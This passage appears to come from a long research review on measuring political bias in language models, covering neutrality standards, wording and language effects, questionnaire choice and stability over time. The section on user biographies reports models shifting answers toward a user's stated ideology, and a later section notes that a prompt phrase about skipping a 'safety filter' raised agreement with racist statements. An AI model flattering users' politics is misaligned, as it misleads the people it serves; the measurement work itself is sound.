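OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. A Princeton field audit, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), supports that objection. In the last days before the vote, 160 Americans used their own accounts to ask ChatGPT set questions. Only two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

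The two results are compatible. Convovo measured which side the model picks when it has to pick one, and the Princeton team measured how often the product picks one for ordinary users. The Princeton figure matters more to a voter who asks for advice, and Convovo's matters more to a company that builds a voting guide on the developer interface. But an answer that recommends no one can still favour a candidate through the facts it emphasizes.

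Responses also vary by model and question. When *The Economist* asked whether schools should teach children that gender identity can differ from biological sex, ChatGPT generally agreed and Grok rejected the idea. Claude set out the arguments and declined to take a side, although it too was closer to Biden's voters on the American map.

### Neutrality as approval from both sides

If neutrality is a matter of conduct, researchers need a standard for it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, based on approval from people who disagree. For each issue, they divide people by their answer to one survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and measure how much each side approves of a response.

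They first discard any response if another response gets more approval from one side and no less from the other side. Economists call the remaining responses the Pareto frontier. The neutral response is the one on this frontier with the smallest gap in approval between the sides, which the researchers call the point of maximum equal approval. By this standard, a refusal that favours neither side is still not neutral if a fuller answer would get more approval from both.

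The researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans over values and took ten prompts on each from Reddit, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones. Five models answered with minimal instructions. GPT-5.4 also wrote one response for each side and a balanced one, which had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. 7,434 Americans each rated four responses without knowing which model had written them. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

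| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default responses show why a small gap is not enough. Their two scores differ by only 0.01, but the balanced response does better with both sides, so Grok's default is not on the frontier of these averages. When Stray and colleagues applied their rule to each issue separately, Grok's default was on the frontier for 5% of the issues. The balanced response was on it for 85% and was the most neutral of the eight for 60%.

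Grok's average gap is small partly because gaps on different issues offset each other, as opposing answers can in a PCT score near zero. Liberals approved of its responses more than conservatives did on abortion and affirmative action, but less on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The other four models' default responses pleased liberals more on average, but most of the defaults pleased conservatives more on school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech.

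The participants' own opinions support treating issues separately. A principal component analysis of their positions produced a first component that ran from liberal to conservative, but several issues fitted it poorly, and views on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to it. Each participant gave a position on only four of the 20 issues, so exactly how each issue relates to the component is uncertain. Many participants also took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others. A model in the middle of the liberal–conservative axis could disagree with such people on every issue they care about.

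This definition makes neutrality testable without a zero point, and it can be applied in any country by running a survey. Its main weakness is that people may approve of a bland answer, or disapprove of an accurate one that mentions inconvenient facts. Stray and colleagues chose disputes over values instead of purely factual ones, but arguments about the minimum wage or gun control also turn on evidence. The result also depends on the candidates, since the "most neutral" response is only the best of the eight tested.

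On average, each side's approval of the balanced response was less than 10% below its approval of a response written for that side. But the gap was 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Some people reject balance itself, such as a participant who complained that school vouchers did not have two sides. Giving both sides equal weight is also a political choice, and the researchers allow for other rules, such as weighting each side by its size.

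### The developers' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI test their models for even-handedness, which is also a matter of conduct. Under Anthropic's "Paired Prompts" method, for example, a model does well if it writes equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage when asked for each separately.

A model can do well on such a test and still be placed almost anywhere on the map. It might write excellent essays for both sides and then, when told to pick an option, choose "strongly agree" on raising the minimum wage. Conversely, a model with a PCT score near zero might write a persuasive essay for one side and a weak one for the other. A model can also treat both sides equally by refusing both requests or answering both badly, so a test has to count refusals and check the quality of both replies.

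Stray and colleagues argue that the developers disclose too little about their testing methods and don't rigorously define terms such as "balance" and "neutral". They also object that the tests cover only the American liberal–conservative divide and that the developers don't ask people from either side to judge the answers. These gaps matter because in July 2025 the White House required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI, and developers now tune their models against such tests. A model tuned to treat American liberals and conservatives alike might still treat the parties in a Dutch or Spanish dispute unequally.

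## Changes in wording, language and what the user says

A model's answer to a policy question can change for reasons unrelated to politics. Sampling can produce different replies to the same prompt, and a model may favour whichever option is listed first or labelled A. But if the prompt hints at the user's politics, the answer may also shift towards the user's views.

Researchers can separate these effects by repeating and varying their prompts. Random variation shrinks as they average more runs of one prompt. A format effect remains however often they repeat the prompt, but its direction is unrelated to the politics of the wording, and averaging over many formats removes most of it. When a model shifts towards the politics of the prompt, researchers can predict the direction in advance. This shift is the hardest effect to average away, because nobody knows what a neutral mix of users and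 wordings would be.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues designed POLI-SHIFT to test for such predictable shifts. They chose ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some topics apply in only one or two of the countries, which leaves 23 combinations of topic and country. For each combination, they used fairly neutral questions from a national election survey as a baseline. They wrote prompts with loaded terms and prompts with loaded premises, with a version of each for each political side. They put these to ten models five times, in multiple choice and in free text. In a separate test, they placed a short biography of the user before the survey questions.

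### When two wordings ask the same question

The test needs pairs of wordings that differ only in their politics. "Undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" come close. Both phrases refer to much the same people, so a law that lets them apply for work permits is the same law whichever phrase is used. Someone who supports the law in one wording and opposes it in the other has no consistent position on it. The phrases don't mean exactly the same thing, though, because "illegal" stresses that these people broke the law, while "undocumented" stresses only that they lack papers.

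The wording differs much more in another POLI-SHIFT pair. One version proposes British military aid to "the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other to "the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation". The policy is the same, but the first version also includes the claim that nobody provoked Russia. A person could support the aid and still reject the second version because it misdescribes the war.

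Two wordings of a question are equivalent if nobody with a consistent view of the policy could reasonably answer them differently. The migrant pair mostly passes this test, but the Ukraine pair fails it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge the problem. When they registered their prediction, they assumed they could keep the meaning constant, but they later narrowed their claim to say only that models are sensitive to loaded wording.

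Their results by topic fit this distinction. The gap between the two versions was largest for Gaza (1.10 points on the five-point scale) and gun control (1.01), and it was 0.86 for Ukraine. Immigration, which supplies the best-known pair of terms, had the smallest gap of the ten topics, at 0.28. Part of the overall effect may therefore come from what the terms assert, although the topics differ in many other ways.

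Reversed questions raise the same difficulty. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 mostly international issues and reversed each question as one of their checks. Swapping "justified" and "unjustified" in a question about Russia's war reverses its meaning. But they also paired "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with the same question about the Israelis, and a model can answer yes to both without contradicting itself.

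### Loaded terms and loaded premises

Across the ten models in POLI-SHIFT, loaded terms moved stances by 0.74 points on average and loaded premises by 1.14. These figures measure the gap between stances on the two sides' versions, so they are larger than the shift from a neutral wording to either version. The table breaks them down by type of model and answer format.

| Average gap, in points | Downloadable models | Closed models |
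|---|---|---|
| Loaded terms, multiple choice | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Loaded terms, free text | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Loaded premises, multiple choice | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Loaded premises, free text | 1.68 | 1.22 |

Every model moved in the predicted direction in all four tests. The reversal rates mentioned earlier were 16.9% of pairs for downloadable models and 4.2% for closed ones, but the closed models differed widely from one another. In multiple choice, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%.

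Random variation can't explain these reversals. When the researchers repeated the same multiple-choice prompt, the downloadable models gave answers on both sides of the midpoint for only about 3% of the prompts with loaded terms, while the reversal rate between the two versions of a prompt was 24%. Chance reversals would also go both ways, but in free text, 7.2% of pairs across the ten models reversed in the direction of the loaded terms and only 0.3% reversed against it.

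The larger figure for premises is weaker evidence that a stance has moved. In multiple choice, the two sides' premises are separate claims, for example that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and that immigration lowers wages. The downloadable models gave the pro-side claims an average of 4.29 out of 5, which is agreement, and the anti-side claims 2.47, which is mild disagreement. A respondent with steady views would do much the same. The researchers reverse the second score to put both on one political scale:

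gap = 4.29 − (6 − 2.47) = 0.76

The gap exists because the models agreed more strongly than they disagreed. In 70.8% of the topic and country combinations, the average answers stayed on the same political side throughout. In another 19.9%, the models agreed with both sides' claims, and these combinations account for 38% of the gap. In free text, a model can score on one side just by explaining that side's claim. The figure of 0.74 points for loaded terms is therefore the better estimate of how much partisan language shifts a stance, though some of it reflects differences in meaning.

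Asking every question in both sides' language and averaging the answers may not cancel out the effect of wording. Pooled over terms and premises, pro-side prompts moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline, and anti-side prompts moved them only 0.23 points the other way. An average of the two would be about 0.25 points from the baseline towards the pro side, which is broadly the liberal one. However, the baseline consists of different questions, so some of this asymmetry may come from their content.

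### What the user reveals

The biographies in POLI-SHIFT combine political ideology, race, gender, age and education in 2,700 ways. The table shows how far a user's stated ideology moved the answers of the eight models with enough usable data, compared with their answers to a user described as politically neutral. Positive numbers mean the answers moved towards the pro side. The last column repeats each model's gap for loaded terms in multiple choice, the format the researchers used with the biographies.

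| Model | Liberal user | Conservative user | Gap for loaded terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.90 | −0.57 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | +0.87 | −0.60 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.52 | −0.63 | 1.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.51 | −0.61 | 1.27 |
| Mistral Large | +0.71 | −0.26 | 1.01 |
| Command A | +0.59 | −0.24 | 1.19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.51 | −0.17 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.46 | −0.16 | 0.35 |

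All eight models moved towards the user's side. Other traits mattered far less than the user's ideology. The largest difference for any of them was 0.28 points, between non-binary users and men in Command A's answers. Ideology accounted for 10% to 37% of the variation that the other variables left unexplained, and no other trait accounted for more than 2%.

No single score captures how easily a model's answers shift. Loaded terms changed Qwen's answers less than those of any other downloadable model, but the difference between its answers to liberal and conservative users was the largest of all the models. GPT-6 Luna's and Claude Haiku 5.5's answers shifted about three times as far for a liberal user as for a conservative one, while DeepSeek's and Llama's shifted slightly further for a conservative.

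The usual explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. But a model might instead be answering on behalf of the person described, because the prompt opens with a first-person biography ("I am a Black man in my 40s") and then puts a survey question to "you". Surveys of simulated voters use very similar prompts to get such answers. Asking for the model's own assessment, and identifying the user only as the reader, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

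Leaving out the biography doesn't guarantee a neutral result either. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Törnberg and Schimmel, who found that scores on political audits shifted with the asker's stated identity. A bare questionnaire may also suggest that a certain kind of person, such as a researcher, is asking.

An explicit instruction to play a role moves a model's score much further than a biography does. In the experiment by Debevc and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the PCT's economic axis without a role, −7.42 when told to answer as a Marxist and +6.94 when told to answer as a supporter of laissez-faire.

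Even so, the models did not adopt every role. When told to answer as the authoritarian left, the seven larger models gave left-wing answers on 74% of the economic items on average, but authoritarian answers on only 48% of the social ones, about what random answers would produce. For example, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. This might show a limit on how far prompts can move these models, or it might equally show that the PCT's concept of authoritarianism fits the far right better than the far left.

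### Instructions, option order and answer keys

Debevc and colleagues measured how much a PCT score depends on choices that few papers discuss. They varied the language (14 options), an introductory note about the test (six), the wording of the instruction (five), whether the question or the options came first, the answer keys (capital letters, small letters, or numbers starting from zero or one) and the order of options and keys. For models playing a role, they also varied the description of the role. There are 134,400 possible combinations per role, so they used Latin hypercube sampling to pick 300 in which every option appears about equally often. Each language, for example, appears about 21 times.

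After setting aside the randomness at a fixed prompt, they divide the rest of the variance among these factors:

variance between prompts ≈ variance due to language + variance due to instruction wording + … + unexplained remainder

The remainder comes from effects that appear only in certain combinations, such as an instruction that changes the answers in Persian but not in French. The researchers express each factor's share as a standard deviation in PCT points, which is roughly how far that factor typically moves a coordinate.

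Language was among the largest factors, often shifting scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction also mattered more than the order of options or the position of the question, although option order noticeably affected some models' social scores. Answer keys had a detectable effect in every model above one billion parameters, except on the social score of Qwen3 8B. With 5,400 prompts per model, even tiny effects are detectable, so these effects may not be large. Storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision made the least difference in the larger models.

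Although these averages are modest, a single phrase can have a large effect. The introductory note that told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" pushed every model towards the authoritarian end, by 0.59 to 3.12 points on the social score when models wrote out their answers before choosing an option. On a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), it raised average agreement with a statement of racial superiority by 1.32 and with a statement on astrology by 1.20. The note seems to make models agree with statements regardless of their content.

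Rewording also changes answers when there is almost no randomness in sampling. Osman and colleagues set the temperature to zero and asked models about politicians' posts in five ways, such as whether they agreed with the post, supported it or viewed it favourably. For Gemma 3 12B, at least four of the five answers matched in 73% of 2,000 cases. Many of the mismatches were between a neutral answer and one that took a side. When the researchers left out neutral and unsure answers, the model's agreement rate rose from about 50% to 68%. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Gemma's 4B version was more consistent than its 12B version, and Qwen2.5 7B was more consistent than Qwen2.5 14B.

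### Generation settings and further training

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* compares the effects of prompts and generation settings in four small downloadable models. It tests ten prompts and two values each for three settings: the temperature, the number of candidate tokens at each step, and the number of alternative texts the software develops in parallel before choosing one. Of these settings, only the last had a significant effect, and only in the Falcon model. The choice of prompt strongly affected economic scores and affected social scores less consistently.

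The settings may still have a small effect. The tests for each setting pooled all ten prompts, so differences between prompts counted as noise and could easily have hidden it. But the settings clearly matter less than the prompt, which fits the earlier finding that lowering the temperature leaves the total variation almost unchanged.

The researchers also tested fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. They fine-tuned each model on eight datasets, four of political text and four of neutral text, and collected 2,693 PCT results. Neutral text changed the social score significantly in 15 of 16 comparisons with the original model, and political text did so in 13 of 16. On the economic axis, the count was 11 of 16 for both. The researchers had expected only the political text to change the scores.

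A dataset without politics seems unlikely to give a model new political values. Fine-tuning probably changes general habits, such as how readily the model agrees or how it reads the instruction, and the PCT turns those habits into coordinates. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt the test, since people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae. Surveys have shown framing effects in people for decades, so some sensitivity to wording is compatible with having an opinion, and the researchers go too far in also claiming that people don't change their answers when a question is framed differently. Sensitivity to unrelated training text is much harder to reconcile with lasting values.

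### Counterarguments and prompts in another language

Alali and colleagues asked nine models a direct question on each of 24 issues, in three phrasings, and took each model's majority answer as its stance. They then tried four changes: adding a short argument for the opposite side, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the question, and translating it into the languages of the countries concerned. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the stance never changed. Mistral 7B's stance changed on 19 issues and Grok-3-mini's on five. None of the changes altered any model's stance on whether Palestinians are oppressed or whether the blockade of Qatar was justified.

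Even the three phrasings of the direct question produced different answers in 42 of the 216 combinations, and this happened at least once with every model. The researchers asked each phrasing only once, at a high temperature of 0.9, so they could not tell the effect of wording from chance. Repeating each phrasing several times would have separated the two.

A change of answer after a counterargument is also hard to interpret. When asked directly, GPT-5 called democratic aspirations the primary driver of the Arab Spring. After an argument to the contrary, it answered that democracy was not the main motivation. A good argument can justify such a reversal, but this one was a single clause, and both answers gave much the same causes, including unemployment, corruption and dignity. The model seems to have changed its conclusion more than its account of the facts.

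Translation had the strongest effect. Among the seven models that could handle the translated prompts, it changed the stance in 30 of 126 cases, or 24%. An opposing argument changed it in 16% of cases for the same models. Translation had a slight advantage in this comparison, because on some issues a change in either of two languages counted. On the seven issues that set countries with different languages against each other, the models took opposite sides in the two languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkey's in Turkish.

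The cross-language shifts that Debevc and colleagues found look small by comparison. A shift of 0.8 points is 4% of the length of a PCT axis, and the roles they gave the larger models kept roughly the same positions relative to one another in all 14 languages. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian, for which models have less training text, moved the scores about as much as French and German did. The researchers conclude that the models use one broadly shared political map, which translation and uneven training data shift slightly.

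The two findings are compatible. Texts in Greek and Turkish tend to take opposite sides on the Aegean islands, so the language of the prompt is a strong political signal. French texts have no comparable shared position on whether the rich pay too much tax. A binary choice between two countries also turns a small shift into a complete reversal, while a PCT coordinate averages over dozens of statements. Testing in several languages therefore matters most for issues that divide people along language lines.

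### Thirty days of the same questions

The best evidence for stability comes from asking the same questions repeatedly over time. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested five chatbot configurations through their ordinary consumer interfaces: Mistral, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, each configuration scored the long-term effect on the United States of 40 actions by the last four presidential administrations, on a scale from −5 to +5. Each also scored 15 hypothetical reforms, for a total of 16,500 judgments.

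Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for Gemini and the Claude models, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. The order of the items changed from day to day but not within a day. Vasilyev attributes most of the increase to the new order, since one day of news should hardly affect the verdict on an old policy. Answers 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than answers one day apart for every configuration except Mistral.

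After 25 days, the answers from Gemini and the Claude models were closer to their own earlier answers (0.46 to 0.62 points apart) than to those of a different model on the same day (0.67 to 0.88). This did not hold for Mistral or between the two Opus settings, which barely differed from each other. In only 4.3% of same-day comparisons between different configurations did one rate an action positively and the other negatively. All five configurations rated the Obama administration's actions highest on average, followed by those of the Biden, first Trump and second Trump administrations.

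The companies caused the main disturbances in the scores. Mistral's interface changed in the middle of the month, and its scores moved about a full point from its earlier answers. On six days, Claude Sonnet gave August 2026 instead of January as the end of its training data, and its scores changed on the same six days. Both Opus settings were markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released a new version. Users would have seen little or no sign of these changes, so a placement made through a consumer interface should be reported with a date as well as a model name.

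Vasilyev found that chatbots give steady answers to a fixed prompt, but changed only the order of the items and didn't test other prompts. Each chatbot also scored all 40 actions in one reply, so its earlier scores could have influenced the later ones and made its verdicts on an administration more uniform. The scores concern the consequences of policies and were not meant to place a model on a political axis. Over longer periods, new versions may matter more. Vasilyev cites research by Nogueira and colleagues, who questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude weekly for 36 weeks and found a small drift to the right, often when a new version was released.

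### Position, quadrant and ranking

Claims about a model's exact position are the least likely to hold when the prompt changes. Suppose that five factors each independently move a PCT coordinate by 0.6 points, which is within the range for language. Their combined standard deviation is the square root of 5 × 0.6², or about 1.3 points. Two careful teams that each used a single prompt could then easily report positions two points apart for the same model. A coordinate given to two decimals is therefore meaningful only as an average over a stated set of prompts.

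A model's quadrant (its side of zero on both axes) changes less often across prompts when the model is far from the centre. With the same spread of 1.3 points, Gemma 3 12B, whose economic score is −2.73, would land on the right for only about 2% of prompts, compared with about 30% for a model at −0.7. This is consistent with Debevc and colleagues' finding that the larger models still leaned left-libertarian when results were averaged over all their combinations.

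That lean persisted under changes that mostly had no political direction. Loaded wording is a harder test because it can push the answers to every item the same way. The average gap of 0.74 points in POLI-SHIFT equals 0.37 on a scale from −1 to +1. If the two wordings moved a model equally far in opposite directions, a model with an average of −0.25 would range from about −0.44 to −0.07 and stay on the same side of zero. With the larger gap DeepSeek V4 Flash showed on multiple choice, the range would be −0.64 to +0.14, which crosses zero. A questionnaire written entirely in one side's vocabulary could therefore move a mildly leaning model into a different quadrant, and repeating the questionnaire would not reveal the error.

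Rankings stay the same when a change of prompt moves all models by about the same amount, which may explain the stable order that Didenko and colleagues found. Loaded terms disrupt rankings more because models differ so much in their response to them. In multiple choice, these terms moved DeepSeek V4 Flash by 1.55 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 0.16. If the two models had the same average over both sides' wordings, DeepSeek would score about 0.7 points above Gemini with one side's terms and about 0.7 points below it with the other's.

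Researchers can check a ranking by giving all models the same set of prompts and counting how often each pair keeps its order. If one model is to the left of another under 290 of 300 prompts, the order is reliable for that questionnaire, even if both models' coordinates move by a point or more.

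## Changes in the questionnaire and the coding scheme

A ranking that holds across 300 prompts may still change with a different questionnaire. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026) reports a test in which 16 leading models took one political questionnaire dozens of times. Changing the order and wording of the questions hardly affected the results. But on the maps that *The Economist* published in 2026, Grok's positions differed surprisingly between two questionnaires.

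### Grok on two maps

On the map based on the World Values Survey, Grok was self-expressive but unusually traditional. According to Why Evolution Is True, the chart shows Grok as more traditional than nearly every country. But on the map of American voters, the Grok models were as liberal on social issues as the other models.

The difference between the items probably explains most of this. The standard traditional–secular axis of the World Values Survey covers five subjects: the importance of God, whether children should learn faith and obedience or independence, national pride, respect for authority, and abortion. *The Economist* seems to have used these or similar items, since it notes that Talkie, a model trained only on text written before 1931, rates God as extremely important and describes itself as very proud of being British. The social axis of the American map also covers abortion,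 but its other subjects (transgender rights, race, gender, immigration and Islam) are not on the survey's axis.

Suppose a score is the average of the five World Values Survey subjects, each rated from −1 (traditional) to +1 (secular). A patriotic churchgoer who wants obedient children and more respect for authority, but thinks abortion can be justified, scores −0.6. If she also supports affirmative action, immigration and transgender rights, she is among the most liberal people on the American social axis. These two placements are compatible, and Grok's two placements may be too.

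The American average also hides some disagreement. Grok objects to teaching children about gender identity, a conservative answer on a subject the social axis covers, so its liberal score presumably comes from the other subjects.

### The PCT against an academic survey

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared the PCT with a second questionnaire on the same 11 models. They distrust the PCT because its makers have published little about how they developed and tested it, and because some statements are loaded or have nothing to do with politics. For the second questionnaire, they took political items from the joint questionnaire of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Together with the PCT's 62 statements, this gave them 89 items.

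They used a definition from political science, that an ideology is a set of connected and stable ideas. By this definition, a model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite has no measurable ideology on that point. To test for this, they had GPT-4 rewrite each statement twice, once in different words and once from the other political side. The second kind of rewrite turned praise for a strong leader who can ignore parliament into praise for a democratic leader who works with it. They combined the three versions with ten ways of asking and ran each combination three times on every model, which produced 88,110 answers.

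Two of the researchers decided which political side each statement favours and whether it concerns economics or culture. Their kappas were 0.77 and 0.76, so even the signs on which every score depends left room for disagreement. They calculate the score in two steps, separately for left-wing and right-wing statements:

support for a side = (agreements − disagreements) ÷ (agreements + disagreements + neutral answers)

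bias = (support for the right − support for the left) ÷ 2

Suppose a model agrees with 60% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, for a net agreement of +0.4. It agrees with 30% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, for a net agreement of −0.2. Its bias is (−0.2 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = −0.3, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

This formula handles blanket agreement better than the PCT's. A model that agrees with everything scores zero, even if one side has more statements, because each side is averaged separately. On the PCT's social axis, where the signs are split unevenly, agreeing with everything moves a model more than four points from the centre. The drawback of this formula is that it counts mild and strong agreement the same.

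Nine of the ten ways of asking produced free text. An existing stance classifier coded it poorly, so the researchers trained the classifier further on 1,320 answers that one of them had labelled as agree, disagree, neutral or unrelated. Two of the researchers then independently coded 264 other answers, with a kappa of 0.68, and settled their differences by discussion. The classifier scored 0.93 out of 1 against these codes, but only on answers where its confidence was at least 0.9. That threshold removed about a third of the data. If hedged answers are the hardest to classify, the threshold removes them more often than firm ones and makes the models' answers look firmer overall than they are.

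No model scored clearly on the right. Instruction-tuned models were further left than their base versions, which scored near zero, and GPT-4 was much closer to the centre than GPT-3.5. Base models' scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left when asked for its opinion and strongly right when asked for a response.

The two questionnaires gave clearly different overall scores for four of the 11 models. GPT-3.5, for example, was further left on the PCT than on the survey items. To compare the rankings, Faulborn and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones:

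tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau between the two questionnaires' rankings was 0.60 on the cultural axis and 0.71 on the economic one. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so if there were no ties, 11 pairs were in opposite order in the two rankings on culture and eight on economics. Some of the agreement comes from the 28 pairs that contain one base model, because both questionnaires tend to put the base model nearer the centre. If the rankings agreed on all 28, then they disagreed on 11 of the remaining 27 pairs on culture, which would make either ranking a poor guide to which of two chat models is more progressive.

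The researchers conclude that the PCT exaggerates the bias of some models, but their comparison shows only that the PCT and the survey items give different results. The survey items have a far better record with people, but that does not make them accurate for language models.

Their main example is also weaker than it looks. GPT-3.5 agreed with the PCT that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support. It also agreed with a survey item that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. The researchers treat these as opposite responses caused by framing, but someone can consistently want generous support for everyone who is willing to work, a condition many welfare states impose. The example also runs against the overall result, because the PCT item drew the more right-wing answer.

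### Asking models where they stand

Kour and colleagues tried a much shorter questionnaire alongside POBs. For each topic with two sides, they asked the model which perspective it aligned with more, for example women's rights or gender conservatism. The model could also answer "neutral" or "prefer not to answer". The positions that models declared were noticeably closer to the centre than those computed from their answers to the POBs items, especially on the progressive–traditional axis. The researchers conclude that models often underestimate their own biases.

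The gap between the declared and computed positions has other possible causes. On the progressive–traditional axis, the declared position is based on eight questions and the computed one on 156. A model is also more likely to follow its training to stay out of political disputes when a question names two political camps than when it asks about a surrogate's right to keep the baby. The computed positions could also be too extreme, since a language model wrote the items and no outside experts checked them for balance.

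People show a similar gap. In 1967, the American opinion researchers Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril found that many self-described conservatives supported liberal policies on specific issues. A model's declared position helps predict how it will describe itself. Its topic scores are a better starting point for predicting its answers about surrogacy or immigration, though Kour and colleagues caution that even these scores may not carry over into the advice it gives.

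### Coding the arguments instead of the stance

In June 2026, *The Washington Post* put political questions to six models and coded which side's arguments each answer contained. The table gives the results for four of the models, as reported in Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The last column is the left-only share minus the right-only share.

| Model | Left only | Both sides | Right only | Difference |
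|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% | 43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% | 7 |

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* adds that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-wing arguments in 70% of its answers, and that Arya, a model the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, did so in 50%.

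Averaging these codes would put Grok and Gemini at the same point on a map, 7 percentage points left of zero. But Grok gave one-sided answers 73% of the time and Gemini 7%. A user who asked both about gun control would get very different kinds of answers.

Both news reports stress that even Grok produced left-wing arguments more often than right-wing ones. The published percentages all fit 30 answers per model, which would mean Grok gave 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones. A difference of two answers is no evidence of a lean. GPT-5.5's 24-to-1 split is strong evidence that it mostly argued for one side on these questions.

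An answer's arguments can be coded differently from its stance. An invented example is "The death penalty may deter some murders, but courts convict innocent people, so states should abolish it." This answer contains arguments from both sides but takes a firm stance against the death penalty. Another answer might say only that wrongful convictions are a serious problem for any death penalty law. Its one argument is left-leaning, but it takes no stance. Claude's 57% therefore doesn't mean that it stayed neutral in 57% of its answers.

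Answer length could matter too. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a short news digest, the *Post* limited answers to 30 words. A model that would normally present the other side in a second paragraph has no room to do so. Gemini, however, nearly always fitted both sides in.

The *Post*'s scheme also counts an answer as balanced if it presents two sides, whatever the question. When the models were asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. The Decoder objects to sorting answers into left and right where one side conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. This is a reason not to treat every one-sided answer as a fault, but the code can still accurately record which arguments an answer contains.

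On trans rights, Grok presented only right-wing arguments. This fits its answer to *The Economist* on gender identity, but would have been hard to predict from its social score, which was "just as liberal as the rest".

Grok's results change again when it is forced to choose between candidates. In the Convovo study described earlier, version 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers. The consumer apps declined to choose, but *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the lead researcher, Tapan Parikh, later used simple prompts to get recommendations from them, which largely matched the earlier results. *PoliticsBench*, one of the tests in which Grok looked less liberal, also placed it to the right of the other models.

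Some of these differences may come from changes to Grok itself. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that Grok was the only one that had changed noticeably as Washington's politics shifted. The *Post* tested version 4.3 and Convovo version 4.7, so comparing their results mixes the effect of the method with that of the version. *The Economist*'s two maps are better evidence that the questionnaire matters, because they come from one study.

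Even with a single coding scheme, the result can depend on which texts are coded. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Posztos (2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's version reads as if a more conservative author had written it.

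Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the biography's author appears, and this relationship is about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Biographies of the most liberal politicians seem further left on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, and those of the most conservative seem further right. A single number for Grokipedia's lean would miss this pattern and would change with the mix of politicians. For example, a study that sampled only Republicans would conclude that Grokipedia leans right.

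### A profile instead of a point

One remedy is to score policy issues separately instead of combining them. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* does this for eight issues, such as a larger welfare state, restrictive migration policy, and law and order. Its 239 statements come from voting advice websites in seven European countries. Each statement appears in six forms, including a negation and a reversal, and each form is paired with 12 different instructions. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of these 72 versions, or 2,160 per statement.

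The score for an issue is the average of the answers after their signs are adjusted, and runs from −1 for consistent opposition to +1 for consistent support. The open models in the study mostly supported environmental protection, a larger welfare state and a liberal society, and mostly opposed liberal economic policy. Nearly all scored close to zero on law and order. On a two-axis map, the strong scores on the other issues would hide these near-zero scores.

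With a profile, researchers also don't have to decide whether environmental rules are progressive or collective. Readers who want axes can group and weight the issues as they choose. But eight scores are harder to compare than two, and researchers still have to decide which issue each statement belongs to and which answer counts as support. A score near zero is as ambiguous for a single issue as for a whole axis.

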